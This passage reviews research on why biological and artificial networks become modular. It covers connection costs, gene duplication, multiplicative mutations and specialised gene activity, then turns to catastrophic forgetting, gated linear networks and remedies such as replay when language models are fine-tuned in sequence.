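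Even when Clune and colleagues generated networks at random, without regard to accuracy, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. Part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the task. They also replaced the retina task with one that doesn't divide into halves, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The connection cost still raised Q, but by less than on the retina task.

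Q itself may account for some of this increase. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten nodes and divided each into the groups that gave the highest Q. The average Q was 0.278 for networks with 20 links and 0.135 for networks with 50, although neither set had any real modules. In a sparse network, chance alone leaves some groups of nodes better connected than others, and a search for the best division finds them. After Espinosa-Soto corrected each score for the number of links, the difference vanished.

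Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 could therefore be a side effect of having fewer links. The separation of left from right is harder to explain this way, because a chance cluster would rarely contain all the inputs from one side and none from the other. Espinosa-Soto found that in simulated gene networks, sparseness was neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity, but it strengthened other pressures towards it.

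### Ruling out other causes

Penalizing connection length could produce modules merely because the pixels of each half lie side by side. Clune and colleagues tested this by placing the inputs in a random order at the start of each run. The median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the result with the normal order, and the median network still had perfect accuracy. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also gave much higher modularity and accuracy than selection for accuracy alone.

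When the program gave each network a random number in place of its connection cost and favoured high numbers, both accuracy and modularity stayed well below the levels that the cost produced. The improvement therefore probably did not come just from having a second objective, which can help by keeping a population varied.

Networks also did not become modular when mutations removed links more often than they added them. Even when removals were ten times as likely as additions, the surviving networks had no fewer links, apparently because selection kept the networks that had retained them.

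The effect also appeared in other tasks. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to compute five separate XORs, and others to compute XORs of XORs. Nearly every run with a connection cost produced separate modules for the separate parts of the problem, while almost none did without it. Another group read a preprint of the work and found that a cost on connections also made computer chip architectures evolve to be modular.

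Clune and colleagues also combined the connection cost with goals that switched between "and" and "or". With a constant goal, the cost produced about as much modularity as goals that switched at the most favourable rate, and more than goals that switched too slowly to have much effect. Combining the cost with switching goals produced more modularity than the cost alone.

These runs also bear on the failed replication, because a second group did obtain modular networks by switching goals on the retina task. The result still seems to depend on the settings. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, a study of forgetting in evolved networks, notes that switching goals promotes modularity only at certain rates of change, and not in all types of network.

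The two explanations may also work in sequence. Selection for adaptability can favour modular networks only once some networks are modular enough to adapt faster. Clune and colleagues suggest that the cost of connections produces this initial modularity, and that selection for adaptability can then increase it.

### From modules to hierarchy

Biological networks are often hierarchical as well as modular, with small modules combining into larger ones. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) tested whether a cost on connections also produces hierarchy. The input to their main task is eight bits, grouped into four pairs. A network can solve the task by computing the AND of each pair, then the XOR of the first two results and the XOR of the last two, then the AND of those. For the input 00 11 01 11, the four ANDs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, both XORs are 1,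 and the answer is 1. Selection depended only on the final answer and the connection cost, so networks could solve the task in other ways.

Mengistu and colleagues scored hierarchy by how unequally influence is spread over the nodes. In a network of N nodes, the influence of node i is

Cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ 1/d(i, j)

where the sum runs over the nodes that a signal from i can reach, and d(i, j) is the number of links on the way. The hierarchy score is

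H = Σᵢ (C_max − Cᵢ)/(N − 1)

where C_max is the largest influence of any node. If one node sends a link to each of the others and there are no other links, H is 1. If every node has the same influence, H is 0.

This score doesn't measure modules within modules, so Mengistu and colleagues also counted how many of the task's intermediate ANDs and XORs each network computed. Over 30 runs per condition, networks that evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical and more modular, and computed more of the intermediate steps. They also found a solution in fewer generations, although final accuracy was similar in the two conditions. Networks that evolved without the cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

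Modularity and hierarchy rose together, with a correlation of 0.92, so hierarchy might have been just a consequence of modularity. To separate them, Mengistu and colleagues ran a third condition that selected for accuracy, low connection cost and low modularity (Q). These networks were no more modular than those selected for accuracy alone, but they were more hierarchical, computed more of the intermediate steps, and adapted faster to a new task.

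This last result complicates Clune and colleagues' account because it shows that a cost on connections can speed up adaptation without raising Q. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the speedup to hierarchy, but they did not separate its effect from that of sparseness. They acknowledge that sparseness might explain some or all of the speedup, because a network with few links has less to change. All their tasks were hierarchical logic problems with one output, and evolution reliably found working networks only when selection also rewarded unusual patterns of answers.

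### Short connections and learning

Simulations of learning had linked short connections with modules two decades before Clune and colleagues' experiments. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) studied networks whose units had positions in space and were biased toward connecting with nearby units. These networks tended to split a task into subtasks, and their units came to respond to small regions of the input, as many neurons in the visual system do.

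In one of Jacobs and Jordan's tasks, the "what and where" task, a network sees one of nine shapes in one of nine places on a grid of 25 pixels and must report both the shape and the place. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, object that Jacobs and Jordan positioned the units so that separate modules for the two subtasks would tend to form. Bullinaria describes a later model that supports this objection. Its connections grew along simulated chemical gradients, and modules appeared only when the connections had a limited length and the outputs for the two tasks were far enough apart. The runs with randomly ordered inputs partly answer the objection for the retina task.

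Clune and colleagues mention a different doubt about the 1992 result, that other learning algorithms failed to reproduce it. They cite Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), but its simulations put no cost on connections and so did not test that result. They tested whether the what-and-where task itself favours modules. Each network learned the task by gradient descent, and evolution determined how many of its hidden units served the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both.

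The answer depended on how training measured the error. With the squared error, the population of small networks became modular. With cross-entropy, a measure now standard for classification, it became completely non-modular and learned better. The reason lies in how far a single step of training moves a weight. For an output o with target t, the step is proportional to

(t − o) × o(1 − o) for the squared error

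t − o for cross-entropy

When an output should be 1 but is 0.01, squared error gives a correction of only about 0.01, even though the output is almost completely wrong. An undecided output of 0.5 gets a correction of 0.125. With cross-entropy, the corrections are 0.99 and 0.5. This difference matters when two tasks share hidden units, because training on one can push an output for the other to the wrong extreme. The output then tends to get stuck under squared error, so separating the tasks helps. With cross-entropy it recovers quickly, and the network can benefit from sharing.

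Bullinaria later returned to the better learning rule and limited the number of connections, without giving the units positions. Now modules appeared again. The two tasks have equally many outputs, so if every permitted link between a hidden unit and an output exists, the fraction of possible links in use is

f = ½ × (1 + s)

where s is the share of hidden units that serve both tasks. With all units shared, f is 1, and with none shared it is ½. In the simulations, the number of shared units fell almost in a straight line as Bullinaria lowered the limit from 1 to ½, and stayed near zero below that. The formula gives the same line, so the networks met the limit almost entirely by giving up shared units.

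The only alternative the design offered was to remove links at random. Selecting each link individually might have produced a better compromise. But the pattern also appeared when Bullinaria replaced the what-and-where task with pairs of classification tasks that had two continuous inputs. One pair favoured shared units and another favoured modules when all links were allowed, but both favoured modules when fewer than half of the possible links were. Real brains have far fewer than half of their possible connections.

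In these simulations, limiting connections slowed learning, and modular networks were only the best option under that limit. In the experiments by Clune and colleagues, the cost made the networks more accurate. The search method probably explains the difference. Random mutation often gets stuck among tangled networks, so anything that moves the population elsewhere can help, whereas gradient descent with a good error measure learns these small tasks quickly without such help. A cost on connections may therefore produce modules in trained networks, but the evolutionary results give little reason to expect it to improve their performance.

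The size of the networks and the choice of tasks are also reasons for caution. The retina networks had at most 14 inner nodes, and most of the tasks in these studies were designed to split neatly into parts. Bullinaria found that limiting connections slowed learning less as networks grew, so a very large network might lose little by being sparse. Even a small connection cost could then more easily keep connections few, but none of these simulations came close to the size of a brain.

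## The case for modules as a by-product of growth, mutation and specialised gene activity

Three other explanations for modules require neither changing goals nor a penalty on connections, both of which place an extra demand on evolving networks. In these explanations, modules arise from the copying of genes, from the way mutations alter the strength of a connection, or from the need for one genome to produce many kinds of cell.

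### Copying genes with their links

When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes copies a gene twice. Most new genes arise this way, and each one adds a node to the cell's protein network, in which the links are physical contacts between proteins. At first the spare gene makes the same protein as the original, so the new node has the same links as the old one. Later mutations remove some of these links from one copy or the other.

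If a protein A has partners X, Y and Z, its copy A′ starts with the same three partners. If a later accident copies X, the new protein X′ links to both A and A′, and A, X, A′ and X′ form a closed ring. Copying therefore adds links only in the neighbourhood of the copied protein.

Suppose that evolution copies every protein in a small network once, removes no links, and leaves each copy in the same group as its original. Each link becomes four, because both of its ends now exist twice. The links inside each group, the link ends in each group and the total links all quadruple, so Q stays the same. Yet the average protein now has twice as many partners, which in a random network would lower Q, as it did in the random networks that Espinosa-Soto generated. Copying therefore preserves the clusters that a small network has by chance, whereas random growth would blur them. Losing links can then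 sharpen the clusters. If protein A has partners in two groups, one copy may keep only those in the first group and the other only those in the second, which removes a bridge between the groups.

Solé and Fernández, in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?*, simulated growth of this kind in networks that had no function. Depending on the settings, this produced either a highly connected network or disconnected fragments. Near the boundary between the two, the networks were modular and resembled real protein networks in other ways too. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Solé and Fernández suggested that selection might have kept real networks near this boundary, sparse but in one piece. Selection would then have favoured connectedness, with modularity as a by-product.

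Solé and Valverde later found that copying and divergence also explain how often certain small patterns of links occur in cellular networks. Biologists use "spandrel" for a trait that arises as a side effect, and *Evolving complexity* (2019) applies the word to these modules. If the modules are spandrels, finding them in a network is not enough to show that selection favoured them.

### Modules in real protein networks

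*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) tested this idea on the protein network of yeast. Wang and Zhang first corrected a flaw in the data. Some laboratory methods identify which proteins stick together in a complex, but not which of them touch each other. Databases then fill in the links by assumption, for example by connecting every member to every other, which itself creates modules. About 10 percent of the links in the yeast data were inferred this way.

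Without the inferred links, the network had 3,696 proteins, 6,403 links and a Q of 0.648. Guimera, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) had shown that random networks can also have a high Q, so Wang and Zhang compared the network with 500 randomly rewired versions in which each protein kept its number of links. The rewired networks had an average Q of 0.576 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, so the real network was 27 standard deviations above that average. With the inferred links included, the difference was 47 standard deviations.

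The modules were only weakly related to protein function. Only 7 of the 22 contained significantly more proteins from at least one functional category than expected by chance. Across all pairs of proteins, sharing a function explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in whether the two were in the same module.

The modules also did not persist between species. The fruit fly's protein network was about as modular as the yeast's, but among 691 proteins with counterparts in both species, the two divisions into modules were no more alike than expected by chance. Individual interactions were much better conserved. Wang and Zhang found 45 that existed in both species, whereas random rewiring would leave fewer than one.

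They then grew a network from two connected nodes. At each of 300 steps, the program copied a random node with all its links, then removed links from one copy or the other until the two shared 90 percent of them. The largest connected part of the result had 212 nodes and a Q of 0.672, which was 29 standard deviations above its rewired versions. Nine more runs gave similar scores. This process alone can therefore produce about as much modularity as yeast and flies have, although a matching score doesn't prove that their networks became modular this way.

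The weak link between modules and function is less conclusive. The yeast modules contained 168 proteins on average, and maximising Q tends to merge small modules in large networks, so groups of five or ten cooperating proteins could be hidden inside them. Earlier studies with much smaller modules had reported a good match with function. Wang and Zhang reply that a handful of proteins can easily share a function by chance. They also accept that protein complexes are probably real functional modules, so cleaning the data removed some of the best candidates. They estimate that the data covered only 25 to 50 percent of yeast's protein interactions.

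Gene duplication can't be the whole explanation. Lorenz and colleagues describe a study of the bacterium *E. coli* which found that its gene regulatory network had grown by taking up genes from other bacteria, not by duplicating its own.

Copying can also produce modules that do separate jobs if selection acts on what the network does. In Soyer's *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, simulated pathways had to respond to different signals. They grew by duplicating and recruiting proteins, and lost proteins and links at random. Separate modules for the signals emerged under constant selection. How long they lasted depended on how often mutations linked proteins already in the pathway.

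### Mutations that multiply

Most simulations of evolution mutate the strength of a link by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues compared this sum rule with a product rule, which multiplies the strength by a random number. The product rule is closer to biology because a mutation typically changes a few of the bonds between two molecules, and the energies of bonds add up. The strength of binding depends exponentially on the total energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength.

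Their simplest model has two link strengths, x and y, and the fitness

F = −(x + y − 1)²

Every point on the line x + y = 1 is a perfect solution, as for the first output in the two-by-two example. Populations reached the line under both rules. They then spread out along it under the sum rule, but gathered near its two sparse points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), under the product rule.

The difference comes from the size of the steps. Suppose the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1, with a mean of 0 for the sum rule and 1 for the product rule. A typical sum-rule mutation changes any value by about 0.1, so a value near zero soon moves away again. A typical product-rule mutation changes a value of 1 by 0.1 but a value of 0.01 by only 0.001. To grow from 0.01 to 0.5, a link would need about 41 increases of 10 percent. Under the product rule, populations therefore drift quickly through the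 middle of the line and slowly near its ends, so they spend most of their time near the ends.

Multiplication also tends to shrink values. A factor of 0.5 is as likely as a factor of 1.5, but undoing a halving takes a factor of 2, which is rarer. Friedlander and colleagues still obtained sparse networks with a rule that made increases and decreases equally likely, so sparsity doesn't require this asymmetry.

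Sparse networks need not be modular, and a second model shows when they are. Signals act on regulatory proteins with strengths given by a matrix B, and these proteins act on genes with strengths given by a matrix A. The overall effect of signals on genes is the product AB, and the goal is to make it equal to a given matrix G. With D signals, D regulatory proteins and D genes, the two matrices have 2D² entries. If G is invertible and has k zeros, the largest number of zeros that A and B can contain together is

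D² − D + k

When D = 3, there are 18 possible links. If every signal must affect every gene, then k = 0 and at most 6 links can be absent. The remaining 12 must connect every signal to every gene, so the network cannot split into separate parts. If each signal must affect only its own gene, then G is the identity matrix, k = 6 and 12 links can be absent. The 6 that remain form three separate chains.

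The goal stayed fixed, and there was no penalty for links. Product-rule mutations found the sparsest solutions for both modular and non-modular goals, but those solutions were modular only when the goal was. Sum-rule mutations met the same modular goal with non-modular networks, because any invertible matrix A works if B is its inverse, and almost all such pairs are non-modular.

The result held for mutations of widely different sizes, but very strict selection prevented modules from evolving, because a population must pass through slightly worse networks to reach the sparse ones. The sum rule also produced sparse networks when link strengths could not be negative, though real genes both activate and repress each other. Both models are linear. The modular goal acts as a template, much as it does in the theory of modularly varying goals, so multiplication explains why a network keeps the divisions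 in its task but not why the task is divided.

### One genome, several patterns of activity

A nerve cell and a muscle cell have the same genes, but some are active in both cells and others in only one. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner propose that the need for these partly different activity patterns divides the network of genes that regulate one another into modules.

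Their simulated networks have ten genes, and each gene's state s is 1 (active) or −1 (inactive). The effect of gene j on gene i is aᵢⱼ, which is 1 for activation, −1 for repression and 0 for no link. At each step, gene i becomes active if

Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ > 0

and inactive otherwise, until the network settles into a stable pattern. The same network can settle into different patterns from different starting states, as cells in different parts of a body do.

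For 500 generations, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner selected networks that reliably settled into one pattern. For the next 1,500 generations, the networks also had to produce a second pattern from other starting states. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to separate the five constant genes from the five that switched.

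The signs of the states explain why. A link from gene j to gene i helps to maintain a pattern when aᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ is positive. This product stays the same in the second pattern if both genes keep their states or both reverse them, so the link has the same effect in both patterns. If only one gene reverses, the product changes sign, and a link that helps in one pattern hinders in the other. Links between genes that keep their states and genes that reverse them therefore cause conflict, and selection removes them. When all ten genes reverse, no link causes conflict, and modularity did not increase in that case.

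A third pattern divided the genes into smaller sets that switched together, and modularity rose again. Because of the modules, networks acquired a fourth pattern much faster if it combined states the modules already produced than if it was random. Unlike the modules that come from changing goals, these lasted for at least 10,000 generations, because the network always had to produce both patterns.

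Espinosa-Soto's 2018 study tested whether sparseness could explain the effect. The scores are in standard deviations above random networks with the same numbers of links.

| Simulation | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Second pattern added, about 30 links | −0.14 | 2.57 |
| Second pattern added, about 71 links | 0.07 | 1.29 |
| Two patterns throughout, links become scarcer | 2.17 | 2.89 |
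| One pattern throughout, links become scarcer | −0.44 | −0.63 |
| Two patterns throughout, starting states vary more | 2.01 | 2.64 |

In networks of ten genes, which have 100 possible links, modules evolved even when about 71 percent of those links were present. Making links scarcer helped modules evolve only under selection for two patterns. The number of links hardly changed as the modules formed, because selection moved links into the modules instead of removing links throughout the network.

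Espinosa-Soto also measured the modularity of 12 networks that control development in plants and animals, taken from published models with between 5 and 94 nodes. All 12 were more modular than the average comparable random network, but only six by more than two standard deviations. If each network were equally likely to fall above or below the average, all 12 would fall above it by chance once in 4,096 times. Each network produces several stable patterns of activity, as the theory requires, but there was no comparison group of networks that produce only one, so we can't tell from this sample whether having several patterns made them modular.

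### Where the effect weakens or disappears

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (Shin and MacCarthy, 2015), described earlier, simulated hosts and parasites with a similar kind of gene network and found no increase in modularity. The hosts and parasites had to produce one target pattern at a time and reach the next by mutation, so links between constant and switching genes caused no lasting conflict. That would explain the main result, but Shin and MacCarthy also built variants that combined features of their model and Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's, and none of these became more modular either. They conclude that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions.

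Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) reached a similar view in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* by changing the search method. When a standard program always kept the ten best networks and chose parents in small contests, modularity fell after the second pattern was added. It rose when the researchers made selection less greedy. In a more careful comparison of 40 runs per setting, average modularity (Q) was 0.34 when the best networks were not automatically kept and 0.27 when they were. Testing every generation from the same starting states also gave lower modularity than drawing new ones each time, which agrees with Espinosa-Soto's finding that more varied starting states increase modularity.

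Even in the favourable runs, modular networks did not become dominant. The fittest networks tended to be less modular than others that were almost as fit. Qin and colleagues took 40 of these fit but less modular networks and deleted every link between the two modules. In 24 of them, this raised fitness above that of any network that had evolved in the run. These fitter networks had not evolved even though the mutation rule favoured such deletions.

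Qin and colleagues suspect that random variation in the fitness scores hid the improvements. In their example, deleting a fifth of the links raised fitness only from 0.947 to 0.950. The same variation seems to help modules appear in the first place, because it lets populations leave regions where neighbouring networks are equally fit. They don't claim to have a full explanation, but the missed improvements show that conflict between patterns can give modular networks such a small advantage that evolution often fails to find them.

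### Bacteria in changeable habitats

The best-known evidence from living organisms concerns metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and building material. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) classified 117 species of bacteria by how variable their habitats are. Species from more variable habitats had significantly more modular metabolic networks, and the researchers took this as support for the theory of changing goals.

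Later work has weakened the finding. *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions* (Takemoto and Borjigin, 2011) found no such relationship in archaea, a separate branch of single-celled life. Archaea live in a narrower range of habitats, so this alone didn't contradict the result for bacteria. But *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis with newer data on metabolic reactions and could not confirm the effect. The earlier correlation was probably due to reactions missing from the databases. Espinosa-Soto notes that the metabolic networks of flies and mammals don't follow the pattern either.

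Even a secure correlation across species would be hard to interpret, because related species tend to share both their enzymes and their way of life. The 117 species therefore amount to fewer than 117 independent comparisons. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* extends the analysis to 1,021 species and compares modularity with genetic distance. It reports that species can reach similar modularity scores with quite different modules. It also raises the possibility that causation runs the other way, with modular species better able to colonise variable habitats.

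Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that variable habitats could also favour modules through specialisation, because a bacterium that switches genes on and off needs one genome for all its environments. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* makes the related argument that the ability to live in several chemical environments may itself favour modular metabolic networks.

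Random environmental change may instead reduce modularity. Hintze and Adami (2008), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, evolved artificial cells that took in simple molecules and built more complex ones. When the supply of these molecules changed unpredictably, the cells' metabolic networks were less modular on average than in a constant environment. The cells had evolved extra reactions to make whatever was missing, which connected pathways that could otherwise have stayed separate.

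### Telling by-products from adaptations

A high modularity score can't distinguish these accounts from selection for modularity, because they all predict high scores. He and colleagues found signs that protein networks have become more modular over evolutionary time, but that trend doesn't show the cause either. A stricter test would compare a real network with simulated ones that grew by the same rates of copying and loss but without selection. If the real network were more modular, the difference would need another explanation. If copying is the main cause, modules should also contain many descendants of the same few genes, whatever those descendants now do. If selection maintains the modules for what they do, their members should share functions and stay together in related species.

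The specialisation account makes the more precise prediction that modules consist of genes whose activity changes together from one cell type to another. Espinosa-Soto's analysis of the network that controls flower development in the plant *Arabidopsis* fits this well. One of the network's three modules determines whether a growing tip produces leaves or a flower, and another determines whether an organ is reproductive. The third separates petals and stamens from the other flower parts. A stronger test would compare the gene networks of related species, some of which have evolved a new cell type or body part. Evidence from arthropods hints at what this comparison might show. The processes that form segments and those that shape limbs interact less in species whose body segments differ greatly than in species whose segments are alike.

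The mutation account is the hardest to test in living things. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment to compare the two rules, because real mutations follow the product rule. They suggest testing it in electronic or mechanical systems, where an experimenter can choose the rule.

How long modules last can also help separate the accounts. Modules that depend on changing goals should decay once the goals stop changing, while those that come from specialisation should last as long as the organism needs its different cell types. The gene network that patterns the segments of a fruit fly has remained a distinct module and performs similar functions in a wide range of related animals. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner think it unlikely that constantly changing demands on the fly's segments have kept the network separate.

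## The case for interference between tasks

Conflict between activity patterns helped divide simulated gene networks into modules, and skills that share weights can conflict in a similar way. A learner that must keep many skills should therefore do better if each skill has its own units, because updates for one skill then do not change the others.

A network with only two weights can show the conflict. Its output is

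y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to turn the input (1, 0) into 1, and task B is to turn (1, 1) into 2. Both tasks use w₁, but only B uses w₂. Starting from zero, training on A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. The output for B is then 1 instead of 2. Training on B by gradient descent on the squared error raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has risen to 1.5, and its squared error has risen from 0 to 0.25.

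If B had two weights of its own, training would raise each of them from 0 to 1, and the output for A would stay at 1. But the shared weights could also have handled both tasks, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. The network therefore had enough weights for both, and it forgot A because it was then trained on B alone.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference. It is also commonly called catastrophic forgetting, the term Robert French used in his 1999 review of the research. People and other animals usually lose old skills gradually as they learn new ones, but artificial networks can lose them very quickly. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* attributes this rapid loss partly to networks spreading the information for a task over many units and connections.

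### Evolved networks that learn during life

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tested whether modules reduce forgetting. Their simulated animals lived for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season had two nutritious foods and two poisonous ones, and an animal met each food once a day and either ate it or left it. The poisonous foods stayed the same throughout a lifetime but differed between lifetimes, so animals could not inherit the knowledge of which foods to avoid. An animal that still remembered the summer foods after a winter had an advantage.

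Evolution determined the wiring of each animal's network, and some of the weights then changed during life. The change in the weight from neuron j to neuron i was

Δwᵢⱼ = η mᵢ aᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two neurons and η is a constant. The factor mᵢ comes from special modulatory neurons, which can speed up, stop or reverse learning at neuron i. Evolution could therefore also influence where and when learning took place.

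Selection favoured good performance in both conditions, and in one it also favoured networks with few connections. Each condition had 100 runs of 20,000 generations. A score of 1 is perfect, and eating everything or nothing scores 0.5.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Median Q | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Median number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
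| Runs with reward signals and food inputs in different modules | 4% | 31% |
| Median score if every change of season erases memory | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Median score without modulatory neurons | 0.70 | 0.72 |

To measure forgetting, Ellefsen and colleagues took the best networks from the 50 best runs in each condition and trained them on the winter foods for 50 days, then on the summer foods for 20. The networks that had evolved with the connection cost remembered the winter foods better and also learned the summer foods better. In a separate test over 80 lifetimes, the number of associations forgotten did not differ significantly between conditions, but the networks evolved with the connection cost had learned more to begin with, so they forgot a smaller share.

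Interference alone did not produce the modules. It clearly harmed the networks that evolved without a connection cost, since erasing all memory at each change of season raised their score from 0.78 to 0.91. Yet after 20,000 generations of selection against forgetting, their Q was only 0.20. As on the retina task, evolution rarely found the useful modular networks without a connection cost. Erasing memory also removed the advantage of the networks that evolved with the cost, which suggests that the advantage came from better retention.

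The evidence that modularity itself improved retention is weaker. Q rose by only 0.05 while the number of connections more than halved, and Espinosa-Soto's random networks show that sparseness alone can raise Q. Ellefsen and colleagues accept that sparseness might also reduce forgetting directly. Their measure of separation concerns reward signals and food inputs, so it doesn't show whether the networks had separate modules for summer and winter.

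Modules also helped little without control over learning. Networks with the connection cost but no modulatory neurons had a Q of 0.33, higher than any median in the table, but scored only 0.72. A module protects an old skill only if learning stops in that module while the network learns something else.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of this protection. Summer and winter foods had separate input neurons, and the learning rule multiplies by the activity of the sending neuron. The winter inputs were inactive in summer, so the weights leading from them could not change, and only later connections could be overwritten. Ellefsen and colleagues suggest testing skills that share inputs.

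### Task modules from gradient descent

Gradient descent can also sort weights into task modules, provided that the network has a quick way to switch between them. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network with the output

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and the numbers c₁ and c₂ are gates that determine how much each matrix contributes. Two tasks alternate in blocks. They require different outputs for the same input, and nothing in the input indicates which task is in force. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the gates.

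Without further constraints, both matrices adjust to the current task, and the network relearns the task after every switch. Sandbrink and colleagues then made the gates learn faster than the weights, and penalised both negative gates and gates whose total size differed from 1. During the first few blocks, the network still overwrote its weights. Later, each matrix matched one task, and the network adapted to a switch mainly by changing its gates.

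A simplified version of the model shows why. A vector wₚ describes how much of each task path p contains, where a path is one matrix with its gate. If e is the target minus the output, then

τ_w dwₚ/dt = cₚe

τ_c dcₚ/dt = wₚ · e

plus the effect of the penalties on the gates. The constants τ_w and τ_c set the speeds, and a smaller value means faster learning.

Suppose that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so each path contains one task, and that only the first gate is open. When the second task begins, the target is (0, 1) but the output is still (1, 0), so e = (−1, 1). Then w₁ · e = −1 and w₂ · e = 1, which closes the first gate and opens the second. Until the first gate closes, the first path's weights move towards the second task at a rate proportional to c₁.

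The speed of the gates determines how much knowledge is lost in the meantime. Let s measure specialisation, from 0 when the paths are alike to 1 when each contains only its own task, and let g = c₁ − c₂. For a fully specialised network, Sandbrink and colleagues derive

s = √(1 − (τ_c/2τ_w)(1 − g²))

During a switch, g goes from 1 to −1, and s is lowest when g = 0. If the gates and weights learn equally fast, s falls to 0.71 before recovering, but it falls only to 0.97 if the gates learn ten times faster.

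Specialised weights also make the gates switch faster, and gates that are further apart speed up specialisation, so the two reinforce each other. The penalties make the gates compete, so that one has to fall when the other rises, but they don't favour specialisation directly, because two gates at ½ satisfy them as well as one gate at 1 and the other at 0. When tasks have many dimensions, a gate receives an error signal from every dimension, so it learns quickly without a faster learning rate.

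Longer blocks produced more specialisation for the same total training time, even though they also gave the network more time to undo what it had learned in the previous block. To a first approximation, the effects of two successive blocks cancel out. But a path that starts with a slight advantage on the current task opens its gate a little further, which makes it learn more of that task. This smaller effect doesn't cancel, and early in training it grows with the square of the block length. Doubling the block length therefore quadruples the effect per block and, since there are half as many blocks, doubles the total.

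Very fast switching between goals worked in the two-by-two model of Kashtan and colleagues because one system could meet both goals. Here, no single matrix can perform both tasks, and the network can distinguish them only because each lasts for a while.

Building the paths into the design makes modules easier to form, so Sandbrink and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer linear network, with a faster learning rate and similar penalties in the second layer. Units in the first layer specialised in one task or the other, and the second layer acted as the gates. In the version with built-in paths, four paths shared the two tasks unless a penalty on squared weights shrank the surplus paths. Specialisation declined as the tasks became more similar. Beyond linear networks, the evidence is limited to image classifiers that switched between two ways of labelling the same pictures.

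### Remembering without modules

A network can avoid interference without giving each skill its own units. In the two-weight example, training on a mixture of A and B leads to w₁ = w₂ = 1, which solves both tasks. Replay works in the same way, by mixing some old examples into the new training data. Even alternating between the tasks works eventually, because the output error on A after each round of B is half what it was after the previous round.

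Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most to the old task. If w₁ stays at 1 while the network learns B, w₂ rises to 1 and both outputs are correct. A third is to change shared weights only in directions that the old task doesn't use. If A's input were (1, 1), A would depend on both weights, but training on a new task could raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing A's output.

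The third remedy is only partly an objection to modules, because tasks that use different directions in the same units have separate subspaces and can still be functionally modular. Replay is the stronger objection because it requires no separation, though one set of weights must be able to perform both tasks. On the contradictory tasks that Sandbrink and colleagues used, a plain linear network trained on a mixture would learn the average of the two answers. Language models face this problem less often, since the prompt usually indicates the task.

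Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, compared the three remedies in a language model with about seven billion weights. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on narrower data) first to classify news, then to recognise sentiment, and finally to extract information in a fixed format. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the first two tasks fell by an average of 21.9 percentage points after the model had learned them. With 10 percent replay, it fell by 1.2 points. A standard method for protecting important weights made no difference, and two methods that restrict updates to certain subspaces reduced the drop only to about 17 points. The model learned the last task almost perfectly in every case. They ran each method only twice, but the advantage of replay was large.

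A geometric example by Ma and colleagues shows how a restriction on updates can fail. Suppose the error on the old task is half the squared distance from the best weights, and training starts at a distance of 1. A small step at right angles to the line towards the best weights hardly changes the error. But after ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction, the distance is √2 and the error has doubled. Every step satisfied the restriction calculated at the start, but that restriction had become out of date. Replay recalculates the old task's error at the current weights, so it can correct such damage as it builds up.

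The old examples can be the model's own outputs instead of the original training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying these outputs reduced the average performance loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.65 with 10 percent replay, and to 2.3 with 1 percent. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that text generated by the model can largely prevent forgetting, but only if the model has enough capacity for both old and new material. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task.

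### Fine-tuning language models in sequence

Without such remedies, forgetting can be severe. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) describes a model that learned four customer-support tasks in turn. Its score on the first task, recognising what a customer wants, fell from 99.5 to 25.9 when training changed all the weights. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the score fell only to 78.6. When the same task came last, the model trained on all its weights scored 98.9 on it.

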